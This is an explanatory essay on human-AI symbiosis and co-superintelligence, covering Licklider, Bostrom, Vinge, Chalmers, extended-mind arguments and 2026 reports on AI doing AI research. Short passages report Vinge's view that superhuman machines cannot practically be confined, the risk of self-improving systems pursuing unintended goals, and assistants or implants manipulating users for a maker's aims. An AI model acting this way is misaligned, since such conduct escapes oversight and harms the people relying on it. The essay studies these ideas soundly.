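# Co-superintelligence and human-AI symbiosis as long-run futures

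## The idea and its origins

Co-superintelligence and human-AI symbiosis are names for a family of ideas about the long-run future of intelligence. Most writing on superintelligence concerns a machine that outthinks people and acts independently of them. A smaller group of writers expects, or at least hopes, that people and machines will together think beyond the human level. Some have in mind joint research, others a direct link between brain and computer, and others a whole society of people and AI systems that works as one intelligence. The idea is older than any capable AI. Its best-known early version is "Man-Computer Symbiosis", which J. C. R. Licklider published in 1960, when a scientist might wait a week for a computer's answer to a question. Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary.

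### Superintelligence and symbiosis

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much better than the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He left open what such an intellect is made of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not have any experiences. By the same reasoning, a human and a machine might qualify jointly if they were connected closely enough to count as one intellect. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do many things that no single person can, they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

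Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* again allowed groups to count as superintelligent, but under stricter conditions. Its general definition is close to the old one: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The book distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

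These forms do not suit human partners equally well. People think at the speed of neurons, and the guide repeats the book's estimate that digital components could run ten million times faster, so the human would slow down any pair competing purely on speed. The collective form seems more suitable, since it grows by adding members or organising them better. However, the work must split into parts that can be done in parallel, and the members must spend effort keeping each other informed. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide concludes that a fast single system can probably do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. If so, people who want a place for humans inside a collective superintelligence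 need a better reason than the extra labour humans would provide.

The threshold for collective superintelligence is also high. Corporations come closer to this form than to the other two, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains, but Bostrom reserved the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any current human group. One participant in the reading group found it odd to base the threshold on how well groups perform in the early twenty-first century, since there is no obvious reason for anything special to happen at that point. Bostrom also remarks, in a passage from the book quoted on organism.earth, that nothing in the definition implies that a more collectively intelligent society is better off, or even wiser.

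The term "symbiosis" comes from biology, where it means a close and lasting association between two unlike organisms. In one form, mutualism, both partners gain. In commensalism, one gains and the other is largely unaffected, as when barnacles live on a whale. In parasitism, one gains at the other's expense, as a tapeworm does. In everyday English the word means only the mutually beneficial kind, and much writing on AI uses it that way. In the biological sense, calling a human-AI partnership symbiotic leaves open whether the human gains, since a person who depends on a machine that gradually weakens his judgement is also in a symbiosis.

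### Licklider's interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) used an example of mutualism, the fig tree and the small wasp that is its only pollinator. The wasp's larva lives in the tree's ovary and eats part of the tree. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, which cannot eat without the tree. Licklider wrote that no such partnership yet existed between people and computers. He hoped that within a few years human brains and computing machines would be coupled so tightly that the pair would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

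Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two similar arrangements. The first was the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from the engineer J. D. North. A person using a power tool or a telescope supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, while the machine only extends the person's arm or eye. There is only one organism in that system. The second was incomplete automation. Licklider observed that in the large computer-centred control systems of the 1950s, the remaining human operators mostly did whatever engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He called these systems semi-automatic, not symbiotic. The distinction is still useful because it can be hard to tell from outside whether a firm keeps people in a process because they and the machine do better work together than the machine would alone, or because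 nobody has yet managed to replace them.

Licklider wanted the coupling to help people at an earlier stage of thought. Computers of his day solved problems that someone had already formulated, and every alternative had to be programmed beforehand. Many problems are hard to think through in advance, and some cannot be stated without a machine's help. For these he proposed guided trial and error, with the computer revealing flaws in the reasoning or unexpected turns in the solution as the person worked. He also wanted computers to take part in decisions that cannot wait. To show how far off this was, he imagined a commander directing a battle with the computing service of 1960. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle is over before the commander receives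 the result, a 20-foot sheet of numbers that suggests a tactic worth simulating.

He acknowledged that he had little evidence that a partnership would be worthwhile. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what one "moderately technical person", himself, did during the hours he regarded as work. Keeping the records soon became his main activity, so he cut back the detail. He still found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, but saw the relation in a graph as soon as it was finished. On one occasion he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise, each of which had measured the ratio of speech to noise differently. He needed several hours of calculation to make the figures comparable, and then a few seconds to learn what he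 wanted to know. He also found that his choice of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing degree on whether the clerical work was feasible.

Licklider's diary cannot establish a proportion for anybody else, and he hoped that his own was not typical. But the figure supports the argument that if preparation fills most of a thinker's day, and machines do it better, then a machine that leaves every judgement to the human can still multiply what the human achieves. The gain depends on the human doing the other 15 per cent better than the machine.

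In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They also handle rare situations for which the computer has no routine. He thought this was one of the operator's most important jobs, because the combined probability of many unlikely events can be substantial. The computer turns hypotheses into models and tests them against data, simulates, plots, retrieves and calculates. It may also use formal statistics to evaluate simple courses of action. It does as much diagnosis and pattern-matching as it usefully can, but has "a clearly secondary status" in those areas.

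That last phrase bears on a later dispute over what Licklider meant. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reads him as the founder of a tradition that treats AI as a colleague and co-equal partner. Tong contrasts this with Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, in which the computer is one component, alongside language, methods and training, of a system that raises a person's capability. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has sided with Engelbart's tradition, and asks designers to stop speaking of "teammates" and build powerful tools that leave people in control. By Tong's account, talk of teammates also blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong. Licklider did write of thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague, but the way he divided the tasks makes the computer more like a very fast junior colleague than a co-equal partner.

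Most of the obstacles he listed concerned equipment, but two also affected the partnership itself. The first was that a large computer was too fast and too expensive to work at one person's pace. He proposed sharing its time among many users through a network of "thinking centers". This would spread the cost, but people would still think more slowly than the computer. The second was language, which he thought might be the most serious obstacle of all. Programmers had to give computers each step in order, whereas people give each other goals and leave the method open. He looked forward to machines that would accept goals, and to speech recognition with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, which he thought was about five years away. In 2026, the equipment he lacked exists, and people routinely give computers goals in ordinary speech. Machines now also form hypotheses and judge results, which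 he had expected humans to do.

Licklider thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then thought to be its own. He noted that a program for proving geometry theorems already worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. He also wrote that it seemed worthwhile to avoid a quarrel with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence by conceding that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He proposed symbiosis for the period before then. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980, which Licklider took to leave about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500", he added, and he expected human thought to be more creative and exciting in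 that period than it had ever been. People who cite the paper in support of a permanent partnership tend to overlook that Licklider did not argue that the human share would last, and that his range for the interim was so wide that it hardly counts as a forecast.

### Amplification as the easier road

Three decades later, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked in *Technological Singularity* how intelligence greater than human might first arise. Speaking at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes. Computers might "wake up" as superhuman minds, or large networks might do so together with their users. The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent. Finally, biology might improve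 the brain directly.

Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, which means using technology to raise human intellectual performance instead of building a separate artificial mind. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had written about amplifying intelligence in 1956. Vinge's contribution was to treat it as a path to superintelligence, and probably a much easier one than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building up from a working mind ought to be easier than first finding out what a mind is and then building a machine that has one. Amplification was also already happening, often without its developers noticing, because every improvement in people's access to information is in some sense a gain over natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could get top marks on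 any existing written intelligence test.

He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and decision-support programs that users guide as much as the programs inform them. He thought office networks should treat a working group as a "combination organism". He was cautious about direct links to the brain, though he thought a slow link of 100 bits per second would help stroke patients. He called a fast link that added something to the brain's own pathways "vastly more intractable".

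That caution weakens his main argument. A finished mind is a good starting point only if someone can attach new capacity to it, and that may be the hard part. The argument also depends on the assumption that AI builders would have to understand human minds before they could rival them. Developers built the AI systems of the 2020s by training large neural networks on data, without having to understand the mind first. Vinge's biological precedents also give his argument mixed support. He cited the biologist Lynn Margulis, who saw mutualism as a great driving force in evolution, and the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who speculated that life began as an adjunct to a more primitive, crystalline kind of life. In Cairns-Smith's account the adjunct later replaced the crystals, which suggests that the original partner in a symbiosis can be displaced.

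Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was also safer, but reported that he could not. He was sure only that it might add options. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". He argued that millions of years of evolution have left humans with baggage that makes them see competition as deadly, and that an amplified human would keep that baggage while gaining the power to act on it. A creature built from scratch might turn out more benign than one "based on fang and talon". This argument challenges the common assumption that a superintelligence with a human inside it must be friendlier to humans, but it does not show that the built creature would be benign. Vinge also thought that humanity's physical extinction was one possible result of superhuman machines, that confining such machines was impractical, and that rules strict enough to bind them would make them inferior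 to unbound rivals.

### Where humans might end up

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered a world in which superintelligence already exists. He defined superintelligence as an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He found four options for people in that world: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Chalmers dismissed extinction as plainly undesirable from a self-interested standpoint. Under isolation, people go on living with little or no contact with the AI systems, perhaps because one side or the other inhabits a virtual world. He expected many people to dislike this as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism. Under inferiority, humans share a world with the AI systems but are the lesser party. He doubted that this could work, since the systems would almost certainly run enormously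 faster than people, and he thought it threatened to make human lives less significant. He allowed that it might be more attractive if the systems valued human happiness above all else, though he still much preferred to be their peer.

Every version of the symbiosis idea concerns the option of integration. Chalmers used the term in a demanding sense, to mean that humans become superintelligent systems themselves. They might enhance their brains, or copy a brain's workings into a computer and enhance the copy. In the long run, he wrote, anyone who wants to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up the biological core entirely, either piece by piece or by scanning the brain and loading the result into a machine. He was unsure that enhancement would come first, because research that does not start from the human brain might well reach superintelligence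 sooner.

Chalmers's scheme leaves a gap between integration and inferiority. A scientist who works every day with a far more capable AI, understands most of what it tells her and sometimes corrects it has not become superintelligent, so she is not integrated. But she is hardly a mere inferior either, as long as her corrections improve the result. Licklider's partnership belongs in this gap, and so does co-superintelligence, the AI researchers Weston and Foerster's term for abilities beyond our present ones that people reach with AI's help. Whether such an arrangement can last depends on how long the human corrections remain useful.

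### Three questions for sorting the scenarios

The scenarios differ in who the partners are, how they are connected, and whether the partnership is meant to last or is a transition to something else.

| Scenario | Partners | Channel | Passage or permanent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider's symbiosis | A person, or a small team, and a computer | Displays, writing, speech | Passage, of perhaps 10 or 500 years |
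| Vinge's "awakened" network | Very many people and computers | Data networks | Passage into an era he thought largely unknowable |
| Vinge's intimate interface | One user and a computer | Anything from a portable device to a brain link | The same |
| Chalmers's integration | A human mind and its nonbiological enhancements | Inside the mind itself | Passage; the biological part probably goes |

What "superintelligent" describes depends on who the partners are. It may describe a single enlarged mind if they are one person and one machine, but if they are a million people and their machines, it describes a group. Any given member of that group may understand very little of what the group knows.

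The communication channel limits how much thinking the partners can share. Speech and text are slow, but they leave each side free to refuse what the other offers. A faster link removes delay but may also blur the boundary between them. Vinge wondered whether bandwidth might one day determine where one self ends and another begins. An extreme case in biology is endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another.

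None of the three founding authors described a lasting partnership between a recognisable human being and a machine that far surpasses her. Licklider expected machines to take over in the end, and Chalmers expected the human partner to stop being biological. Vinge's best hope was that humans would become their own successors, and even then he asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown so large could have for the one it started as. Anyone who hopes for a lasting partnership has to supply reasons that the founding texts don't give, starting with what humans would still contribute once machines had far surpassed them.

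## What it means for a human and a machine to think together

Whether people can still contribute to a partnership with far more capable machines depends partly on what kind of partnership it is. A surgeon looking something up, a crew landing an aircraft and a board setting company policy all think with the help of something or someone else, but in different senses. Researchers who study people and machines together also use different senses. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, a review of their terms, reports that those in the cybernetic tradition see agency as extended through the body, while students of distributed cognition see it as arising across whole networks of people and technology. Researchers on "hybrid intelligence" treat agency as something to adjust for each task.

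### Four grades of shared cognition

Each scenario for a joint human-machine superintelligence relies on one of four grades of shared cognition. The grades differ in what solves the problem and in who holds the goals and makes the judgements.

| Grade | What solves the problem | Whose goals and judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | The person, with better information or stronger means | The person's alone |
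| Distributed process | The whole arrangement of people and devices, no part of which carries out every step | Those of the people in it; the whole needs none |
| Joint agency | The group | The group's own, which can differ from those its members keep |
| Merged mind | One thinker | A single set, with no separate human or machine set beside it |

The order is not one of power. A well-organised distributed process might solve problems that defeat any merged mind.

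Licklider used the phrase "mechanically extended man" for a person using a tool. The best-known study of a distributed process is *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), in which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a team on a US Navy ship finds the ship's position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship sight landmarks and report compass bearings by telephone. Another sailor writes the bearings down, and a plotter draws each one as a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross, and the team repeats the process every few minutes. Nobody does the whole calculation, and part of it is done on the chart, where drawing lines takes the place of trigonometry. Hutchins therefore treated the team and its instruments together as the system that computes the position.

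This claim does not imply that any individual sailor's mind has expanded. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* draws the same distinction. Theorists of the extended mind ask when a resource is part of an individual's cognitive system, while researchers who study distributed cognition ask how people, artefacts and established practices coordinate the work.

Joint agency requires more than coordination. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has representations of how things are, motivations about how they should be, and the capacity to act on both. Their main reason for attributing such judgements to the group comes from a problem with voting. Suppose two doctors and an AI system must decide whether to prescribe a drug, which they will do only if it is both safe and effective. One doctor thinks it is both,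 the other thinks it is safe but ineffective, and the AI system rates it effective but unsafe. A majority judges the drug safe and a majority judges it effective, but a majority also opposes prescribing it, so a panel that adopts the majority view on every question contradicts itself.

To stay consistent, the panel needs a rule. If it votes only on safety and effectiveness and draws its conclusion from those two results, it will prescribe a drug that two of its three members would withhold. List and Pettit concluded that one cannot generally infer a group's judgement on a question from its members' judgements on that question. In a pair of one person and one machine, a disagreement leaves no majority, so some rule has to settle who prevails. If the rule always favours the same party, the pair's judgements are that party's.

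In a merged mind, the human and the machine are a single thinker, so neither can outvote the other. What the human remembers and what the machine stores guide the same actions and serve the same goals. If the memories and the stored information conflict, that thinker is inconsistent, rather than two thinkers disagreeing.

### The extended-mind argument

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that an ordinary notebook can be part of a person's mind. If they are right, a human mind could merge with a machine without surgery. A notebook has no mind of its own, however, so their example is not a merger of two minds.

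Clark and Chalmers begin with thinking and move on to beliefs. In the video game Tetris, a player must judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape 90 degrees in her mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who reported these figures, found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, and not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player whose neural implant rotates the shape. Few people would deny that the implant's work is part of her thinking, and the button does the same work outside her head. They conclude that if a process would count as part of someone's thinking if it happened in the head, it counts wherever it happens. Philosophers now call this the parity principle.

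The philosopher Brie Gertler notes that the step from processes to beliefs is the more contentious one. It runs as follows.

1. Inga hears of an exhibition, recalls that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it.
2. What makes stored information a belief is its role. It is there when she needs it, and together with her wishes it explains what she does.
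3. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. The address in the notebook has the same role for him.
4. Being inside or outside the skin is not by itself a relevant difference. To insist that it is would assume the point in dispute.
5. So Otto, too, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and the notebook entry is part of what that belief consists of.

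Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Clark and Chalmers support it with three conditions that the notebook meets. It is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can easily retrieve the information in it. When he reads an entry, he automatically endorses it. They also mention a fourth feature, that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason, but they leave open whether belief requires this.

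Clark and Chalmers do not include speed of connection in their criteria. They imagine a woman named Lucy whose biological memory has only a low-grade link to the rest of her brain, and they see no reason to deny that she believes what she can still readily recall. On their view, then, bandwidth does not decide where a mind ends, although Vinge wondered whether it might. The external resource can also be another person. One partner in an unusually interdependent couple might hold some of the other's beliefs, and a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. They conclude that the self extends too. Otto himself is a coupling of organism and notebook, so interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

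### Coupling is not constitution

Adams and Aizawa open their reply, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a thing is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with the thinker. The nerves that end at a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it, and the release of neurotransmitters is coupled to the muscle's contraction but is not part of the contraction. A rock that someone always carried and trusted implicitly would still not be part of her memory.

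Adams and Aizawa argue that whether something counts as cognitive depends on the kind of process that goes on inside it. They propose a two-part "mark of the cognitive". First, cognitive processes involve non-derived content, meaning that at least some of their representations do not get their meaning from a convention. A white flag means surrender because people agreed that it does, but a pattern of neurons cannot get its meaning this way because nobody can pick out the pattern to assign it one. Second, cognitive processes obey their own causal laws, such as those of human memory, which notebooks do not follow. Adams and Aizawa present this as an empirical finding about present brains and tools, and they concede that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

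Clark has replied to both the first part of the mark and the charge of fallacy. He objects to the first part of the mark because people can think by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets, and the meaning of such circles is conventional. Adams and Aizawa answer that the history of a mental image, which may include a convention, is separate from what gives the image its content now. *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), a post on Aizawa's blog, quotes Clark's reply to the charge of fallacy, which is that coupling is often best seen as showing whose a process is, in the way that dense traffic between the two halves of the brain helps to make them one system instead of two. The post objects that owning a thing does not settle whether it is a mere tool or something that thinks.

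This objection is sound as far as it goes, but the case for Otto also rests on premise 2, which defines belief. The coupling conditions help to show that the notebook entry meets that definition. The weak point is how closely the notebook's role must match that of human memory. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, argues that arguments from parity lead either to "cognitive bloat" or to an impasse over how finely to compare roles. Every address book is a memory if storing and retrieving information is enough, but Otto's notebook fails if the role includes the way human memories fade and blend with one another. Some defenders have given up parity for this reason. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of theorists who hold that a tool may extend thinking by doing what the brain does not. Its example is actors who used props, plot diagrams and bodily positions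 to keep a huge number of roles in mind.

Some of the opposing evidence is out of date. Adams and Aizawa argued that devices process information differently from brains, noting that DVD players, cell phones and digital cameras could not process language or recognise faces in varied conditions. Machines can now do both, so a gap in ability no longer supports the objection, though it survives because machines may work on principles quite unlike the brain's. Neither side has shown where a mind ends, and both accept that people can use machines constantly and be closely connected to them. Anyone who claims that a human and a machine have merged therefore has to say which role the machine plays and why that role matters.

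### When the external part reasons

A language model composes answers that its user has never seen, unlike Otto's notebook, which contains only what he has put there. If belief requires past endorsement, the model's output cannot count as the user's belief. The condition of automatic endorsement is a bigger problem. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that language models are often confidently wrong, so a sensible user checks what they produce. By the classical conditions, a model used well is therefore "consulted, not extended". Clark's later wording of the condition contrasts a trusted resource with other people's opinions, which we scrutinize. The more an AI system resembles another thinker, the more reason its user has to treat its output as someone else's opinion.

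Better models would weaken this objection, because a user could reasonably stop checking a system that had proved more reliable than her memory. But she could infer little about the system's aims from its getting facts right. The classical conditions do not mention aims because a notebook has none. If a company could alter Otto's notebook overnight to lead him past its shops, he would still carry it everywhere, read it easily and believe it. The altered entries would therefore meet the three main conditions, and the means of manipulating him would count as part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto believes what a tamperer has written, but did not answer. A defender may reply that brains also contain cravings their owners disown, but no other party controls a craving, and it cannot change its approach when its owner resists.

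Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders", which they take from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold. A user need not automatically endorse an extender, and the term allows for the dangers of an adaptive helper: loss of the skill it replaces, dependence, and manipulation through the extender. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) goes further, arguing that an assistant which models its user can become part of the user's mind if the two adapt to each other, the assistant's function is equivalent to the one it takes over, and the two are causally coupled. Critics must then either reject functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their roles, or name something measurable that is still missing. One candidate is separate aims, which would show when the user's interest and the supplier's diverge. Until then, an assistant might match its user's choices perfectly.

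Clark has also asked whether a language model can itself be extended. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a system called Digital Andy from 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words. They cut the text into passages and turned each into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, an application converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the prompt it sends to an OpenAI model. Although the answers depend on a store outside the model, the three concluded that Digital Andy is not an extended system. That conclusion is easy to accept because the application looks up the passages and the model only receives them, whereas Otto consults his notebook himself. It shows that one of the thesis's originators does not count every useful external store as an extension. Digital Andy does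 not test whether a model can extend its user's mind.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, draw the strongest practical conclusion, which is that people should regard AI as part of the self. They argue that safety has to come from "co-regulation", in which human and AI constrain each other within one system, rather than from constraining an external machine. The human sets goals and makes value judgements, while the AI finds patterns and explores alternatives. They see AI use moving through three stages, from tool to social agent to part of the self, and warn that AI already filters what people notice before they begin to deliberate, and that ordinary oversight cannot reach this filtering. They propose that systems show their sources where possible, communicate uncertainty, make it easy to compare sources, and prompt users to verify when the stakes are high.

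These are sensible precautions for dealing with a second party. A person doesn't co-regulate with a notebook, and "reciprocal constraint", the paper's phrase, requires two parties. The arrangement it describes fits joint agency, or a carefully designed distributed process, better than it fits a single self. The paper's evidence of integration includes listening summaries that Spotify users accept as self-knowledge and predictive text that makes people's writing more alike. Both show influence, which Adams and Aizawa would readily grant.

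One of the proposed measures is also flawed. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring the coupling by the mutual information between the human's and the AI's decisions, that is, by how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a given spread of decisions, a user who copies every suggestion gets the highest possible score, because the AI's decision fully predicts hers, although she constrains nothing. The measure is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show whether the human or the AI leads. Their alternative, how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, would expose the copying. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework, and that claims based on chatbots may not hold for systems that act over long periods.

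Some of the ethical questions can be addressed without first settling where minds end. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI system is only scaffolding for someone's reasoning, anyone who systematically disrupts it owes a justification proportionate to what the disruption cuts off.

### Three test cases

A navigator working alone uses a chart as a tool, because she chooses the course and judges the result. On Hutchins's ship, the chart is also part of a distributed process, and it can be both at once. The crew may have joint agency, since they have orders and can share a view of where the ship is, but the chart takes no part in that. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the chart comes close to being part of the navigator's mind while she is on watch, because it is constantly at hand and easy to read. It fails their condition of automatic endorsement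 if she does her job well, because sandbanks move and a careful navigator checks the chart against the measured depth.

Suppose a mathematician states a theorem, a computer finds a proof, and a separate program checks every step against the rules of logic. She relies on the result, but the proof is too long and strange for her to follow. This is a distributed process, because she and the machines established the theorem together. Her belief in the theorem does not require an extended mind, because she can remember it. The reasoning is outside her head, and Otto's case does not show that she understands it, because a notebook can supply a belief without supplying an understanding of why it is true. Her reason for believing the theorem is instead that the checker is reliable and the formal statement means what she intended. Joint agency would require more, perhaps a research programme whose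 direction she and the machine settle together, because the judgements are hers if she alone decides what to prove and what to accept.

**A person whose implant offers thoughts that feel like her own** looks most like a merged mind. The implant meets the three main conditions better than Otto's notebook does. It is always there, it takes no effort to use, and she endorses its suggestions automatically because she cannot tell them from her own ideas. Clark and Chalmers would give little weight to the feeling that the thoughts are hers. They say that what Otto experiences when he retrieves information doesn't affect whether that information is a belief, and by the same reasoning a feeling of ownership does not make a thought hers. The case for one mind is fairly good if she can weigh the suggestions against her other beliefs and reject those that do not fit, and if the device serves her own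 aims. If it serves its maker's aims, it lets another party influence her decisions without her noticing. She might report the same experience in both cases. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what the extended-mind thesis implies for the legal protection of minds. Whether she would survive a complete merger is a further question.

### Which grade each scenario needs

Joint research needs only a distributed process. Scientists and AI systems could make discoveries together that neither would have made alone, even if the group had no goals of its own and no one's mind had grown. Co-superintelligence, however, is a claim about abilities that *humans* reach with AI's help. In a distributed process, the ability belongs to the whole system, and the people in it may be no more able than before, as with the mathematician. To credit the humans with the ability, an advocate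 has to show that they understand more or can do more themselves, or that they direct the work through goals and judgements that still affect the outcome.

A society of people and AI systems can qualify as a collective superintelligence on performance alone, since the term is defined by how well the parts perform jointly. A distributed process can be enough, as when markets solve problems without anyone intending the solution. Saying that the society "decides" or "wants" something implies joint agency, which requires a way to form consistent judgements and act on them. Better forecasts from a crowd of people and machines would be evidence of collective performance but not of joint agency.

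Merger through a brain-computer interface is the only one of these scenarios that requires a merged mind, but its advocates often argue for it by citing weaker forms of joint thinking. *Instrumental succession* calls the merger of humans and AI "a present reality" because language models are built from human thought and reason in human concepts. That describes where the models came from, but a reader raised on Aristotle may also think in his concepts without forming one mind with him. A faster link or a higher joint test score wouldn't be enough either, since a person using an excellent tool could have both. The evidence would have to show that when the person's beliefs and the machine's stored information conflict, a single thinker resolves the conflict by its own standards, rather than one party giving way to the other.

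## Doing AI research together

Joint research depends less on shared cognition than the other routes to a combined superintelligence, and it is already under way at the leading AI companies. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster (2025), who work at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, argue that the field should make joint research a goal in its own right and build AI that does AI research with people. They expect this to produce superintelligence sooner and more safely than building AI that improves itself.

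### Co-improvement and self-improvement

Weston and Foerster call an AI system self-improving if it gets better without human involvement, and they sort the methods by how much of itself the system can change. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while people decide everything else. Newer methods let a model create its own training tasks or grade its own answers, and a few let it alter its own architecture or code. Under recursive self-improvement, a system could change all of these and design a series of increasingly capable successors. In December 2025, Weston and Foerster considered this still theoretical, but also dangerous, because people might misuse such a system or it might pursue goals nobody intended.

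In co-improvement, people also build the first system, but they then keep working with it to build the next one. They make the AI more capable, and it adds to what they know and can do. Weston and Foerster list activities that humans and AI would share across the whole research cycle. They choose a problem, build a benchmark (a standard test) to measure progress on it, think up methods, design and run experiments, and analyse the errors, which may suggest the next problem. The list also covers computing infrastructure, practical applications, writing papers, and developing safety methods and the values that AI systems should follow. In group research, an AI system would help many people structure a debate and find a consensus.

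Researchers were already using AI to write code and prose in 2025, but Weston and Foerster want AI to become better at collaborating on research. They observe that AI became good at coding because developers put great effort into it, and they want the same effort put into research collaboration, with benchmarks to measure it and training data to improve it. Their aim is better research, which they contrast with "AI scientist" systems that automate the production of papers from start to finish.

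Read literally, Weston and Foerster's definition of co-superintelligence is easy to meet, since it requires only abilities "beyond our current ones". An astronomer who can classify a billion galaxies with AI's help has an ability that nobody had before, but she is nowhere near superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. But elsewhere they hope to endow both AIs and humans with superintelligence "through their symbiosis". New discoveries would be enough to show that the literal definition had been met, but this more ambitious goal requires people themselves to think far better than they do now.

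### The argument for the joint route

Weston and Foerster do not number their steps, but their reasoning comes to this:

1. At present, people and AI systems excel at quite different things, so they do better research together than either would alone.
2. AI systems will become better research partners if developers train and test them for it.
3. Better joint research will find the paradigm shifts that AI still needs sooner than AI alone would, because AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully.
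4. People who take part at every step can steer the research towards results that are good for humanity.
5. The joint route is therefore both faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement.

Weston and Foerster give the pairing of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with the neural network AlexNet as one example of a paradigm shift. Another is training ever larger transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on text from the web. Researchers tried many wrong approaches before they found these combinations, and Weston and Foerster infer that anything that improves research will shorten the search.

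The argument depends on the words "at present" in step 1. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, so their argument about speed holds only while people contribute something the AI lacks. In 2026, several groups tried to measure the size of that contribution.

### Who does the research

The AI company Anthropic published an index in September 2026 of how much of its own AI research its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less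 than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so roughly two thirds was at level 3.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave a similar picture the same month. It announced an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four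 to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system.

Both companies were reporting on themselves. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic built its index from internal records, including Slack messages, and acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain, which may well have been the harder ones.

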